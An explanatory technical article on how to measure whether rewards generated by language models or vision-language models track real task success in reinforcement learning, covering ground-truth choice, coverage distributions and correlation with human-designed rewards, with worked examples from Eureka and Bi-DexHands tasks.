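# Measuring how faithfully automatically specified rewards track task success

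## Machine-specified rewards and the two questions asked of them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number from a reward function after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. In the standard setting, the learning algorithm has no other information about the task, so a mistake in the reward function becomes a mistake in what the agent learns to do.

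Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, and they find it hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. A large language model can now write a reward function as program code from a one-sentence task description, and a model trained on images and captions can score a picture of the scene by how well it matches that sentence. Both methods produce a generated reward, meaning a reward function that a machine specifies from a task description. Evaluators must then check whether such a reward tracks real success at the task, and the procedures they use can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward.

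### The basic concepts, on one task

In one of the tasks Ma and colleagues used to test their system, also named Eureka, a simulated robot arm is in front of a closed cabinet. The task description is "To open the cabinet door", although the variable names in the simulator's code refer to a drawer.

The environment's *state* at each time step consists of the positions of the arm's joints, the position of the hand, and how far the cabinet is open. The agent observes 23 numbers that describe this state and chooses an *action*, here 9 numbers that move the arm and its gripper. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. After each action, the simulator computes the next state. This step from one state to the next is a *transition*, and the *reward* is the number assigned to it.

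A whole attempt at the task, written out as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return of a trajectory τ under a reward R as

g(τ; R) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

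where s stands for a state, a for an action, and γ for the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds 0.37 to the return, and the same reward after 300 steps adds 0.05. A policy that opens the cabinet quickly therefore earns more than one that dawdles. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. It is optimal for a particular reward function, and whether it also opens the cabinet depends on what that function rewards.

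### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the cabinet is a success indicator, which returns 1 if the task is accomplished and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues count the task as accomplished when the cabinet's joint position exceeds 0.39. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and may never pull the cabinet open. If it never does, every trajectory has a return of zero, and the algorithm cannot use the returns to rank them.

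Designers respond by adding intermediate rewards, for instance for bringing the hand near the handle, closing the fingers on it, and each centimetre of opening. The resulting dense reward differs between a poor attempt and a slightly better one long before either succeeds. However, these additions can bias the agent towards sub-optimal policies, as *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out. Suppose a designer gives 0.1 for every step in which the hand touches the handle and 1 for opening the cabinet, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, an arm that holds the handle indefinitely collects a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, while an arm that opens the cabinet at once collects about 1, so the optimal policy for this reward is never to open the cabinet.

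*Potential-based shaping* is a form of added reward that avoids the problem. It adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for a transition from state s to state s′, where φ is any function of the state, such as closeness to the handle. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so two rewards that differ only by such a term define the same task even though they give different numbers for the same transition.

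### Code rewards and embedding rewards

A *code reward* is a program that a language model writes over the simulator's state variables. Ma and colleagues print one that Eureka produced for the cabinet. Condensed, and with shorter variable names, it runs:

```
reach  = 1 / (1 + 20 * hand_dist)
grasp  = exp(-20 * (left_dist + right_dist))
pull   = exp(20 * opening)
reward = reach + grasp + pull
```

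The three distances are from the hand and each of its two fingers to the handle, and `opening` is the joint position that the success indicator also uses. Evaluating the formula at four invented positions gives a rough sense of its scale.

| Position of the arm and cabinet | Code reward | Success indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers 0.5 from the handle, cabinet closed | 1.09 | 0 |
| Hand at the handle, each finger 0.02 away, cabinet closed | 2.45 | 0 |
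| Same grip, opening 0.20 | 56.05 | 0 |
| Same grip, opening 0.40 | 2,982.41 | 1 |

Each of the first two terms is at most 1, while the third grows exponentially, so reaching and grasping matter at the start of training and become negligible once the cabinet begins to move. A reader can see this in the code, which is one practical advantage of code rewards. However, code rewards need access to the state variables. A simulator supplies these directly, but Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *RoboCLIP* that even the height of a lifted object is hard to obtain without full state information.

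An *embedding reward* needs only a picture and a sentence. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, into which a neural network converts an image or a text. The network in many of these studies is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, both producing vectors in the same space. Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward in a state as the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

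R(s) = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a two-dimensional toy example, the sentence "an open cabinet" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A picture of the closed cabinet with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.60, and a picture of the half-open cabinet with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96.

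Any connection between these numbers and cabinets comes from how developers train CLIP. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the training objective as making each image in a batch more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images. This objective is comparative, so it does not set a level of similarity at which a task counts as done or require similarity to grow evenly as a door swings open.

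In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) show that the similarity between a robot's camera view and the specification "open cabinet" can rise as the robot carries out a successful trajectory. They compare the difference between the current and first camera images with the difference between a goal image and a starting image. A single successful trajectory is only an illustration, and a reward must also stay low when the robot fails.

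Embedding rewards can be sparse as well as dense. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a method that converts the similarities into a probability that the agent has reached the stated goal, out of a set of possible goals, and gives a reward of 1 only when that probability passes a threshold. Sontakke and colleagues embed a video of the whole episode and compare it with the embedded task description. Their agent receives the similarity score as its reward at the last step and zero at every earlier step.

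### The reward design problem

If a reward need not equal the success indicator, some other standard has to decide which reward is best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed one, borrowing from evolution. They separate the reward function, which drives learning, from a fitness function F, which scores what the agent actually does over its lifetime. In the notation of a later article, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, take an agent A, a set of candidate rewards, and a distribution of environments. Each candidate r, in an environment E drawn from the distribution, produces a history h of the agent learning and acting on r. The optimal reward is

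r* = the candidate r that maximises the expected value of F(h),

where the expectation runs over environments and histories. The fitness function translated directly into a reward is itself among the candidates. By definition, then, the optimal reward never does worse than rewarding fitness directly, and it may do better.

In one of the 2009 experiments it did much better. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step in which the agent was not hungry. Thirst did not count towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and found that every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, with fitness peaking at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time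 without achieving high fitness.

Ma and colleagues adapt the definition to generated code. Their version has a world model M (the states, the actions and the transition function), a space of reward functions, a learning algorithm A_M that turns a reward R into a trained policy A_M(R), and a fitness function F that assigns a score to any policy. Given a string that describes the task, the problem is to output reward code R such that

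F(A_M(R))

is as high as possible. A single specified environment replaces the distribution of environments, and F scores a policy where Singh and colleagues scored a lifetime that includes the learning. For the cabinet, F is the success indicator. The designer may consult F only by submitting a policy for evaluation, which is why Eureka searches by training policies on batches of candidate rewards and revising the best one.

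Both definitions measure a reward only by the policy it yields. The values that R gives to particular states enter the formula only through training. A reward could rank a closed cabinet above an open one in many situations and still be optimal in this sense, if the learning algorithm arrived at a policy that opens cabinets. The result also depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently when the optimiser's settings change, so a low F(A_M(R)) may be due to the training. Each evaluation also requires a training run.

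### Reward fidelity and policy outcome

An evaluator can instead examine the reward itself by collecting states or transitions, computing the generated reward for each, and comparing the values with the *ground truth*, the evaluator's chosen standard of task success. *Reward fidelity* is how closely the generated reward agrees with that standard, independent of any policy trained on it. *Policy outcome* is how well a policy trained on the generated reward performs against the ground truth, usually measured by its success rate. Optimising F(A_M(R)) seeks a good policy outcome and does not take reward fidelity into account.

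Anyone measuring fidelity has to decide which differences between rewards to disregard, because some differences do not affect the task. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the reward values but not the task. Singh and colleagues mention a simpler case: in their continuing environments, adding a constant to every reward does not alter optimal behaviour. Rocamonde and colleagues use EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences of this sort and requires no policy training. They list it separately from evaluating trained policies by the ground-truth reward, which they say is the most popular way to evaluate reward models.

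*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) measured both quantities in the same experiments. The language model GPT-3 is given a description of an episode and asked whether the agent did what the user wanted, and a parser converts its answer into a reward of 1 or 0. "Labeling accuracy" is how often these rewards match the true ones during training, and "RL agent accuracy" is how well the finished policy performs under the true rewards. In the Ultimatum Game, where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, the two accuracies changed together. Removing the explanation from a single-example prompt lowered labeling accuracy by 31.67% on average and agent accuracy by 28.8%.

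That close match is partly due to the game lasting only one time step. The agent only has to learn which answer earns the reward, and it cannot miss a distant success or settle for an intermediate reward. Both can easily happen in the cabinet task, and there the two measurements disagree. The code reward shown above had a correlation of −0.30 with the human-designed reward for the same task, so it tended to be high where the human reward was low. Yet policies trained on it outperformed those trained on the sparse reward by 11.98 times the gap between policies trained on the human-designed and sparse rewards. However, the correlation was measured against one designer's dense reward, and it could have been measured against the success indicator instead. In the four positions tabulated earlier, the code reward is highest exactly where the cabinet counts as open.

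## Choosing the ground truth and the transitions to compare on

The two conflicting results for the cabinet reward depend on the standard used to decide what counts as success and on the states or transitions used to compare the reward with that standard. Both choices come before any measurement.

### Four candidate standards

The success indicator is the natural first candidate for the ground truth, because a simulator can compute it in any state and the answer is yes or no. Ma and colleagues print a fitness function for each of their 29 tasks, next to the description that the language model received. Twenty of the tasks come from Bi-DexHands (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*), a benchmark in which two simulated robot hands manipulate everyday objects. The first task below is the cabinet, and the others are from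 Bi-DexHands.

| Task | Description, condensed | Fitness function | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrankaCabinet | Open the cabinet door | 1 if joint position > 0.39 | How the arm opens it |
| Over | Throw an object from one hand to the other | 1 if distance to target < 0.03 | The object's orientation |
| Kettle | Pour the water from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Whether any water leaves the kettle |
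| TwoCatchUnderarm | Throw two objects at once, each to the other hand | 1 if the two distances sum to less than 0.06 | Each object's own distance (0.05 and 0.005 pass together) |
| PushBlock | Push two blocks to their goals | 1 if both are within 0.1, 0.5 if only the left one is | Credit for the right block alone |

A policy can therefore pass some of these tests without carrying out the instruction. A threshold can also be loose. Ma and colleagues summarise SwingCup as rotating a cup by 180 degrees, but any rotation within 45 degrees (0.785 radians) of the target counts as success.

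The indicator also needs a rule for whether success persists after the object leaves its target. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints adapted versions of the benchmark code, and the program for Over contains two measures of success. One is 1 only in the steps when the object is at its target. The other becomes 1 when the object first reaches the target and stays 1 until the episode ends, so the episode counts as a success even if the object then falls to the floor. An evaluator who compares rewards one transition at a time needs the per-step version.

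Many of Eureka's fitness functions give a scale with no point at which the task counts as done, rather than an indicator of success. Among the nine tasks from the simulator's own collection, only the cabinet task has a plain success test. The humanoid's function is the distance it gains in each step, and the quadcopter's is its negative distance from a fixed position.

A human-designed dense reward also gives a scale, but it includes the designer's opinion of how to do the task. The cabinet reward in *Going Beyond Heuristics* has terms for the hand's distance to the handle, its alignment, the placement of the fingers and the opening of the drawer, minus a penalty for large actions. If a finger goes too far past the handle, the whole reward becomes −1, which the programmer explains in a comment as preventing "bad style in opening drawer". An arm in that position with the drawer fully open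 receives −1 even though it satisfies the success indicator.

The reward for Over shows how such an opinion affects a comparison. Chen and colleagues define it as

r = exp(−0.2(αd + θ)),

where d is the distance to the goal, θ is the angle in radians between the object's orientation and the goal orientation, and α is a weight. An object exactly at its target earns 1 if it faces the right way and exp(−0.2π) = 0.53 if it is half a turn off. The success indicator is 1 in both cases, and the description does not mention orientation. A generated reward that ignores orientation would follow the description and still lose agreement with the human reward.

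Human-designed rewards can also be flawed. Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from the human reward on several Bi-DexHands tasks, and the resulting rewards outperformed the originals on all of them. They suggest that designers know which state variables matter but are less skilled at combining them. A human reward can also miss the same failures as the indicator. Bi-DexHands simulates the kettle's water as many small balls, but its reward formula uses only the distances from the hands to the kettle and bucket and from the spout to its goal. Comparing a generated reward with this formula would not reveal that the kettle stayed full.

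People can judge qualities that a formula leaves out. Ma and colleagues showed 20 people pairs of videos of a running humanoid, one trained with the best original Eureka reward and the other with a reward revised using written human feedback. A large majority preferred the revised version, although it ran a bit slower. The instruction was to run "as fast as possible" and the fitness function measured forward progress, so the two agreed with each other but not with what most viewers preferred.

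Those viewers watched whole episodes. Labels of single states contain less information, because a picture of an open drawer does not show how the arm opened it, and few people could tell an opening of 0.38 from one of 0.40. Labels also exist only for states that someone has looked at. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which introduced EPIC, suggests training a proxy reward on a large set of human data and using it in place of the true reward. This extends human judgement to new states, but the proxy's errors become part of the ground truth.

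The written instruction is closest to what the user asked for, but it contains no threshold for success. The human-designed cabinet reward gives bonuses at openings of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.39, and any of these could count as "open". The instruction can also name the wrong object. The cabinet's success test measures the joint of the top drawer, so an arm that opened a door as instructed would fail.

### An audit of the door tasks

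Sometimes the instruction is false. Four Bi-DexHands tasks involve a pair of doors, and their fitness functions use the distance between the two handles, which grows as the doors open. In the table below, the second and third columns give the descriptions and tests that Ma and colleagues print, and the fourth gives the goal according to the benchmark paper.

| Task | Description in Eureka | Test in Eureka | Goal in the benchmark paper |
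|---|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Handle distance < 0.5 | Close an open door |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Handle distance < 0.5 | Close an open door |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Handle distance > 0.5 | Open a closed door |
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Handle distance < 0.5 | Open a closed door |

The benchmark's reward formulas support the names. Chen and colleagues give

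opening: r = 0.2 − d_left − d_right + 2·d_handles

closing: r = 0.2 − d_left − d_right + 2·(1 − d_handles)

where d_left and d_right are the distances from each hand to its handle. The reward for opening rises as the handles move apart, and the reward for closing falls. The code in *Going Beyond Heuristics* agrees, since DoorOpenInward succeeds there when the handles are more than 0.5 apart. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) likewise describes Door Open Outward as pushing the door open.

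The names are therefore right, and all four descriptions in Eureka's appendix are reversed. Three of the four thresholds fit the names. The exception is DoorOpenOutward, an opening task whose threshold tests for closed doors, so the doors would pass before the hands moved. This may be a misprint, or it may be the test that Ma and colleagues ran, and we can't tell which from the appendix alone. Comparing the description with the threshold would not have exposed the error, because both wrongly treat the task as closing the doors.

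The reversal probably began as a copying error. Chen and colleagues describe the tasks in pairs, as in "a closed/opened door to be opened/closed", and someone splitting that phrase could easily have attached each half to the wrong name. Ma and colleagues took official descriptions from the benchmark's repository where possible, so the mistake may be older than their paper.

Later papers repeat the error. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024) corrects the descriptions of the opening tasks but keeps the reversed ones for the closing tasks, along with the wrong threshold for DoorOpenOutward. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) and *R^2E* (2026) also contain reversed descriptions.

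If a language model follows the description of DoorCloseInward and writes a reward that grows with the handle distance, the reward will rank every failing state above every passing one, and an evaluator who trusts the description will blame the model. Eureka had some chance of recovering because the description includes the task's name and the model received success rates after each round, whereas an embedding reward has only the sentence describing the task.

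The same appendix has another mismatch, in the number of objects. Ma and colleagues give CatchOver2Underarm the same description as TwoCatchUnderarm, with two objects in the air at once, but the fitness function for CatchOver2Underarm has only one distance, and the code in *Going Beyond Heuristics* tracks only one object.

### The coverage distribution

With the standard fixed, the evaluator still has to choose where to apply it. A *coverage distribution* D assigns a probability to every transition (s, a, s′), and a fidelity score is in effect an average over it:

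disagreement = average of ℓ(R(s, a, s′), R*(s, a, s′)) for transitions drawn from D,

where R is the generated reward, R* is the standard and ℓ measures how far apart two values are. A transition to which D gives no probability has no effect on the score.

An invented example with the cabinet shows how much this matters. Reward A is 1 as soon as the cabinet is half open, which is too early, and reward B is always 0. The table gives the percentage of each kind of state in four samples and how often each reward equals the success indicator.

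| Source of states | Closed, hand away | Closed, handle gripped | Half open | Open | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 98 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Training run | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Expert | 20 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 75% | 60% |
| Hand-picked | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75% | 75% |

B is useless for training, yet it scores higher than A on two of the four samples, largely because those samples contain few successes.

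*Random transitions* over-represent states near the start, and how much of the task they contain varies. Chen and colleagues collected a million samples from a randomly initialised policy and used them to test four algorithms that learn only from stored data. On the benchmark's project page, PKU-MARL's *Bi-DexHands*, where a score of 100 corresponds to ordinary training in the simulator, the best score was 1.0 on Hand Over and 34.9 on Door Open Outward. The gap may arise because a hand moving at random can push a door open by accident but will rarely throw an object to a particular spot. However, the scores measure learning, so they are only indirect evidence of how much of each task the data contains.

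*Transitions from a training run* include more partial successes, but they over-represent whatever the policy was learning to do at the time, which depends on the reward it was learning from. Gleave and colleagues tested rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. In a maze task, the policy trained alongside one such reward had an average true return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward had a return of only −27.3. Gleave and colleagues infer that the reward was reasonable on the first policy's transitions but poor on the new policy's. Testing the reward only on the first policy's transitions would have made it look better than it was.

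*Expert data* over-represent success and the direct path to it. *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) trained a policy on Bi-DexHands tasks, collected successful trajectories and used 100 per task. A set of only successes cannot show whether a reward stays low when the robot fails, and if the success test is wrong, the set will contain the wrong trajectories. The documentation for Minari's door-opening dataset, *Door*, describes the expert distribution as narrow.

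*Hand-picked labelled states* over-represent clear cases, since people tend to choose pictures they can label with confidence. A single state also lacks the action and the next state, so it cannot test reward terms such as the penalty for large actions.

A mixture of policies covers more transitions than a single policy. Gleave and colleagues combined random and expert behaviour in the maze, and they recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions. Sampling s and s′ independently would give even broader coverage, but most of the sampled transitions would be impossible.

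### States that only an optimised policy reaches

All four sources tend to miss the states that a policy reaches by maximising the generated reward. Random actions do not maximise anything, experts pursue the real task, and people label the situations they think of. Transitions from a training run help only if the policy optimised the same reward for long enough. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards any state with a mistakenly high reward, however rare that state is elsewhere. If random behaviour reaches such a state once in a million steps, a sample of a million independent transitions has a 37% chance of missing it, even though the finished policy may spend most of its time there.

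The exponential term in Eureka's cabinet reward is about 3,000 at an opening of 0.40, but it would rise to about 8.9 million if a simulator fault let the joint reach 0.80. Random and expert data would probably not contain that position, so the reward would look the same on that data with or without the fault.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind, called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one location in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. That location is far from the agent's starting point and behind a wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it and the expert is even less likely to. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4. Of the three coverage distributions in the main comparison, EPIC gave a large distance between Mirage and the true reward only with the mixture, because the expert part got round the wall and the random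 part strayed from the expert's path.

That mixture worked because it included transitions that exposed the flaw. A more direct remedy is to train a policy on the generated reward and add that policy's transitions to the sample, but this requires the training run that a fidelity test is supposed to avoid. It also means that each candidate reward is tested on a different distribution of transitions. To compare candidates fairly, the evaluator has to pool the transitions from all the trained policies and score every reward on the whole pool.

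### A procedure before measuring

1. Write the standard down as a formula or a labelling rule. Include the threshold, whether it applies to a step or an episode, and any part of the instruction that it leaves out.
2. Compute it on known cases: the starting state, a clear success, a near miss on each side of the threshold, and an episode in which a success comes undone. For DoorOpenOutward, the starting state alone would expose the printed test.
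3. Read the exact description that the reward generator received against these results, and settle any conflict in the environment's code.
4. Record the source of every transition: which policy produced it, which reward that policy was trained on and for how long, and whether anyone filtered the data for success.
5. Compute the fidelity score separately for each source before pooling them. If the scores differ widely, report them separately, because the pooled figure then depends mainly on the proportions of the mixture.

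## Correlating a generated reward with a reference reward

An evaluator can compute the generated reward and the reference reward for every transition in a sample, then check whether the two rise and fall together. A correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It takes little computation, and several papers on generated rewards report it.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Let xᵢ be the generated reward for transition i and yᵢ the reference reward, with means x̄ and ȳ over the sample. The *Pearson correlation* is

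r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

A transition raises the numerator when both rewards are above their means or both are below, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. r is 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. Adding a constant to either reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change r.

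The *Spearman correlation*, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The evaluator replaces the lowest reward with 1, the next lowest with 2 and so on, and gives tied values their average rank. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned models of a robot's environment, describes Pearson as measuring linear agreement and Spearman as measuring rank agreement. Any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards leaves ρ unchanged, even if it is nonlinear.

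Neither coefficient is defined if one of the rewards is the same on every transition, because the denominator is then zero. This happens with a success indicator when the sample comes from random actions that never succeed.

A success indicator also limits how high the coefficients can go. Suppose a dense reward rises evenly with progress, and the top 10% of transitions are the successes. The reward ranks every success above every failure, yet both coefficients are only 0.52. In a large sample with no ties in the dense reward, the highest possible Spearman coefficient is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of successes. At p = 0.01 it is 0.17. A low correlation with a success indicator may therefore be due more to the rarity of success than to a flaw in the reward.

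### The procedure

1. Choose the reference reward and collect transitions.
2. Compute the generated reward and the reference reward for each stored transition. Use the raw values, before the learning algorithm rescales them.
3. Plot one against the other. A curve, a separate cluster or a few extreme points will be obvious in the plot and invisible in the coefficient.
4. Compute both r and ρ. If ρ is much higher than r, the two rewards mostly agree on the order and disagree on the size of the differences.
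5. Record the spread of the generated reward, since neither coefficient depends on it.
6. Repeat the calculation separately for each task, each source of transitions and each stage of training.

The last step guards against a misleading pooled correlation. In a hypothetical example, the generated reward is 1 and 2 on two early transitions where the reference reward is 2 and 1, and 11 and 12 on two late transitions where the reference is 12 and 11. The correlation is −1 within each pair but 0.98 when the pairs are pooled, because both rewards rise from the early to the late transitions. *WorldArena 2.0* gives the same warning about pooling tasks and reports task-specific coefficients next to the pooled ones.

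The evaluator can also correlate totals for whole episodes. *ARCHER* (2026), which concerns rewards for language models that reason through problems, does this with one reward score per attempt and a reference that is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Episode totals suit a reference that applies only to finished attempts, but they can hide steps where the reward was misleading.

### A worked example with an exponential reward

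Suppose the task is to bring a hand to a handle at distance d. The reference reward is −d, and the generated reward is exp(−20d), a form that language models often produce. The evaluator has five transitions.

| d | Reference, −d | Generated, exp(−20d) | Reference minus its mean | Generated minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 0.769 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.135 | 0.1 | −0.096 | −0.010 |
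| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.213 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.002 | −0.1 | −0.229 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0003 | −0.2 | −0.231 | 0.046 |

The products of the paired deviations sum to 0.213. The squared deviations sum to 0.100 for the reference reward and 0.751 for the generated reward, so r = 0.213 / √(0.100 × 0.751) = 0.78. Both rewards rank the five transitions in the same order, so ρ = 1.

Two rewards can have a Spearman correlation of 1 and still define different tasks. For example, one policy might spend two steps at d = 0.1, while another spends one step at d = 0 and one at d = 0.4. Without discounting, the first policy has the higher return under the reference reward (−0.2 versus −0.4), but the second has the higher return under the generated reward (1.00 versus 0.27).

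Moving the five transitions further away, to d = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, subtracts 0.2 from every reference value and multiplies every generated value by exp(−4), or 0.018. Neither change affects Pearson correlation, so r is again 0.78, and ρ is again 1. But the generated reward now varies by less than 0.02 over the whole range, and moving the hand from 0.6 to 0.5 raises it by only 0.00004. An agent that starts at that distance may have too weak a signal to learn from, which the correlation does not show.

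A learning algorithm that rescales rewards would help with their small overall size but not with their unevenness, because 86% of the variation comes from the single move between 0.3 and 0.2.

The scale of a generated reward also matters when something outside the generated code adds to it. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Eureka to a robot hand that rotates objects by touch. They note that Eureka added a fixed success bonus to the reward the language model wrote, which can hamper learning because the scale of the generated part varies widely. With the original prompt, none of their five language models produced a reward that trained the hand to more than 0.18 rotations per episode. When the models could scale the bonus and a penalty for early termination inside their own code, and also received a full list of the variables, the best reward from each model trained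 it to more than 5. Multiplying the generated part by 100 would change its balance with a fixed bonus, but not its correlation with any reference.

An exponential reward can still be strong enough to guide learning, though. For a task in which a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation, Eureka wrote exp(−20 × rot_diff), where rot_diff is the orientation error. In the training log that Ma and colleagues print, the average reward was 0.03 at first and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 at the later checkpoints, while the number of consecutive successes climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. The policy evidently got close enough to its targets for the steep part of the curve to guide it. The average reward probably stayed flat because the environment sets a new target after each success, which raises the error again. Correlating average reward with successes across those later checkpoints would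 therefore underrate the reward.

The prompt that Eureka sends to the language model includes an instruction to rescale, rewrite or drop any reward component that is nearly constant throughout training, on the grounds that the algorithm cannot optimise it as written. In one humanoid reward, the posture component stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 while the velocity component rose from about 1 to 235, so the total would have correlated almost perfectly with the velocity component alone.

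### Eureka's comparison with human rewards

Ma and colleagues used correlation to test whether Eureka's rewards were new. GPT-4, the language model behind Eureka, might have reproduced a human-designed reward with cosmetic changes, and comparing the text of the two programs would not settle the question. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found such duplication among Eureka's own samples, where two rewards for a running "ant" robot had the same logic but different names for one quantity, `forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`. Two such programs return the same values, so their correlation is 1.

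The experiment covered the nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator's collection, whose human rewards are widely used in research. For each Eureka reward, Ma and colleagues computed both that reward and the human reward on every transition from the run that trained a policy on the Eureka reward, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two. They plotted this correlation against the Eureka reward's human normalised score, where 0 is the performance of a policy trained on the sparse reward and 1 is that of a policy trained on the human reward.

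Most of the generated rewards correlated weakly with the human-written ones and outperformed them. A few correlated negatively and still performed significantly better than the human-written rewards. The average correlation per task fell as the tasks became harder and their states had more dimensions.

Ma and colleagues explain the downward trend by supposing that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different and better reward. Another explanation is that GPT-4 may have had fewer published rewards to imitate, since their figure caption describes the low-correlation tasks as less common in the research literature as well as more high-dimensional. A complicated task also offers more variables to include or leave out, so two competent designers would probably differ more on it. Nine tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

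The correlation also depends on the transitions used to compute it. Eureka compared each generated reward with the human reward on transitions from that reward's own training run, so two points on the plot can differ because the rewards differ or because the policies visited different states.

### Two negative correlations

Ma and colleagues print two rewards with negative correlations and suggest that such rewards reveal design principles that run counter to human intuition. For the first, the task is again to turn an object to a target orientation. The correlation was −0.26 and the human normalised score was 1.45. The rotation part of the code, condensed, is:

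```
q = sum(object_rot * goal_rot)
q = min(q, 1 - q)
rot_reward = exp(-0.5 * q)
```

Each orientation is a quaternion, a list of four numbers. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so the sum in the first line is either 1 or −1 when the object matches the target. The sum is 0 when the object is half a turn away. According to a comment in the program, the second line keeps the value between 0 and 1, but this is false when the sum is negative.

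| Angle from the target | Rotation reward if the sum is positive | Rotation reward if the sum is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 60° | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward rises steadily as the object approaches the target when the sum is negative, but when the sum is positive, an object facing the wrong way gets the same reward as one facing exactly the right way. The fingertip part of the reward is also odd. A fingertip 0.09 from the object contributes 0.41 to an average, while one 0.11 away contributes 1, although a separate penalty applies when any fingertip is more than 0.1 away.

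This looks more like two mistakes than a design principle. They make a negative correlation with a sensible reward unsurprising, although the code alone does not show how much each contributed to the −0.26. The rotation part still peaks at the target orientation, which may be why the policy did well.

The second example is the cabinet reward, with its correlation of −0.30 and score of 11.98. Its exponential opening term makes the Pearson correlation depend almost entirely on the few transitions where the drawer is far open. The four positions tabulated in the first section had code rewards of 1.09, 2.45, 56.05 and 2,982.41. Suppose a human-designed reward gives the first three positions 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, for a correlation of 0.95. Now suppose the drawer is open in the fourth position but a finger has gone too far past the handle, so the human reward is −1 under the "bad style" rule that *Going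 Beyond Heuristics* reprints. The correlation over all four positions is then −0.86.

A single transition reversed the sign of the correlation. If the Eureka policy often opened the drawer that way, the published −0.30 could have the same cause, and a plot of the two rewards would show it. The same four code rewards have a Pearson correlation above 0.999 with the success indicator.

### Correlation and performance in later work

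Field and colleagues report the correlation with a human-designed baseline in the same table as performance. They had five language models generate rewards for the rotation task, then used the best reward from each model to train policies for 8 billion simulation steps. The figures below are for the best policy trained with each reward. An episode lasts at most 30 seconds and ends early if the policy strays too far from the task.

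| Source of the reward | Correlation with the baseline | Rotations per episode | Episode length (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed baseline | 1 | 4.92 | 27.2 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.40 | 5.48 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 5.46 | 24.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 0.35 | 5.41 | 23.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.47 | 5.38 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 0.42 | 5.26 | 22.9 |

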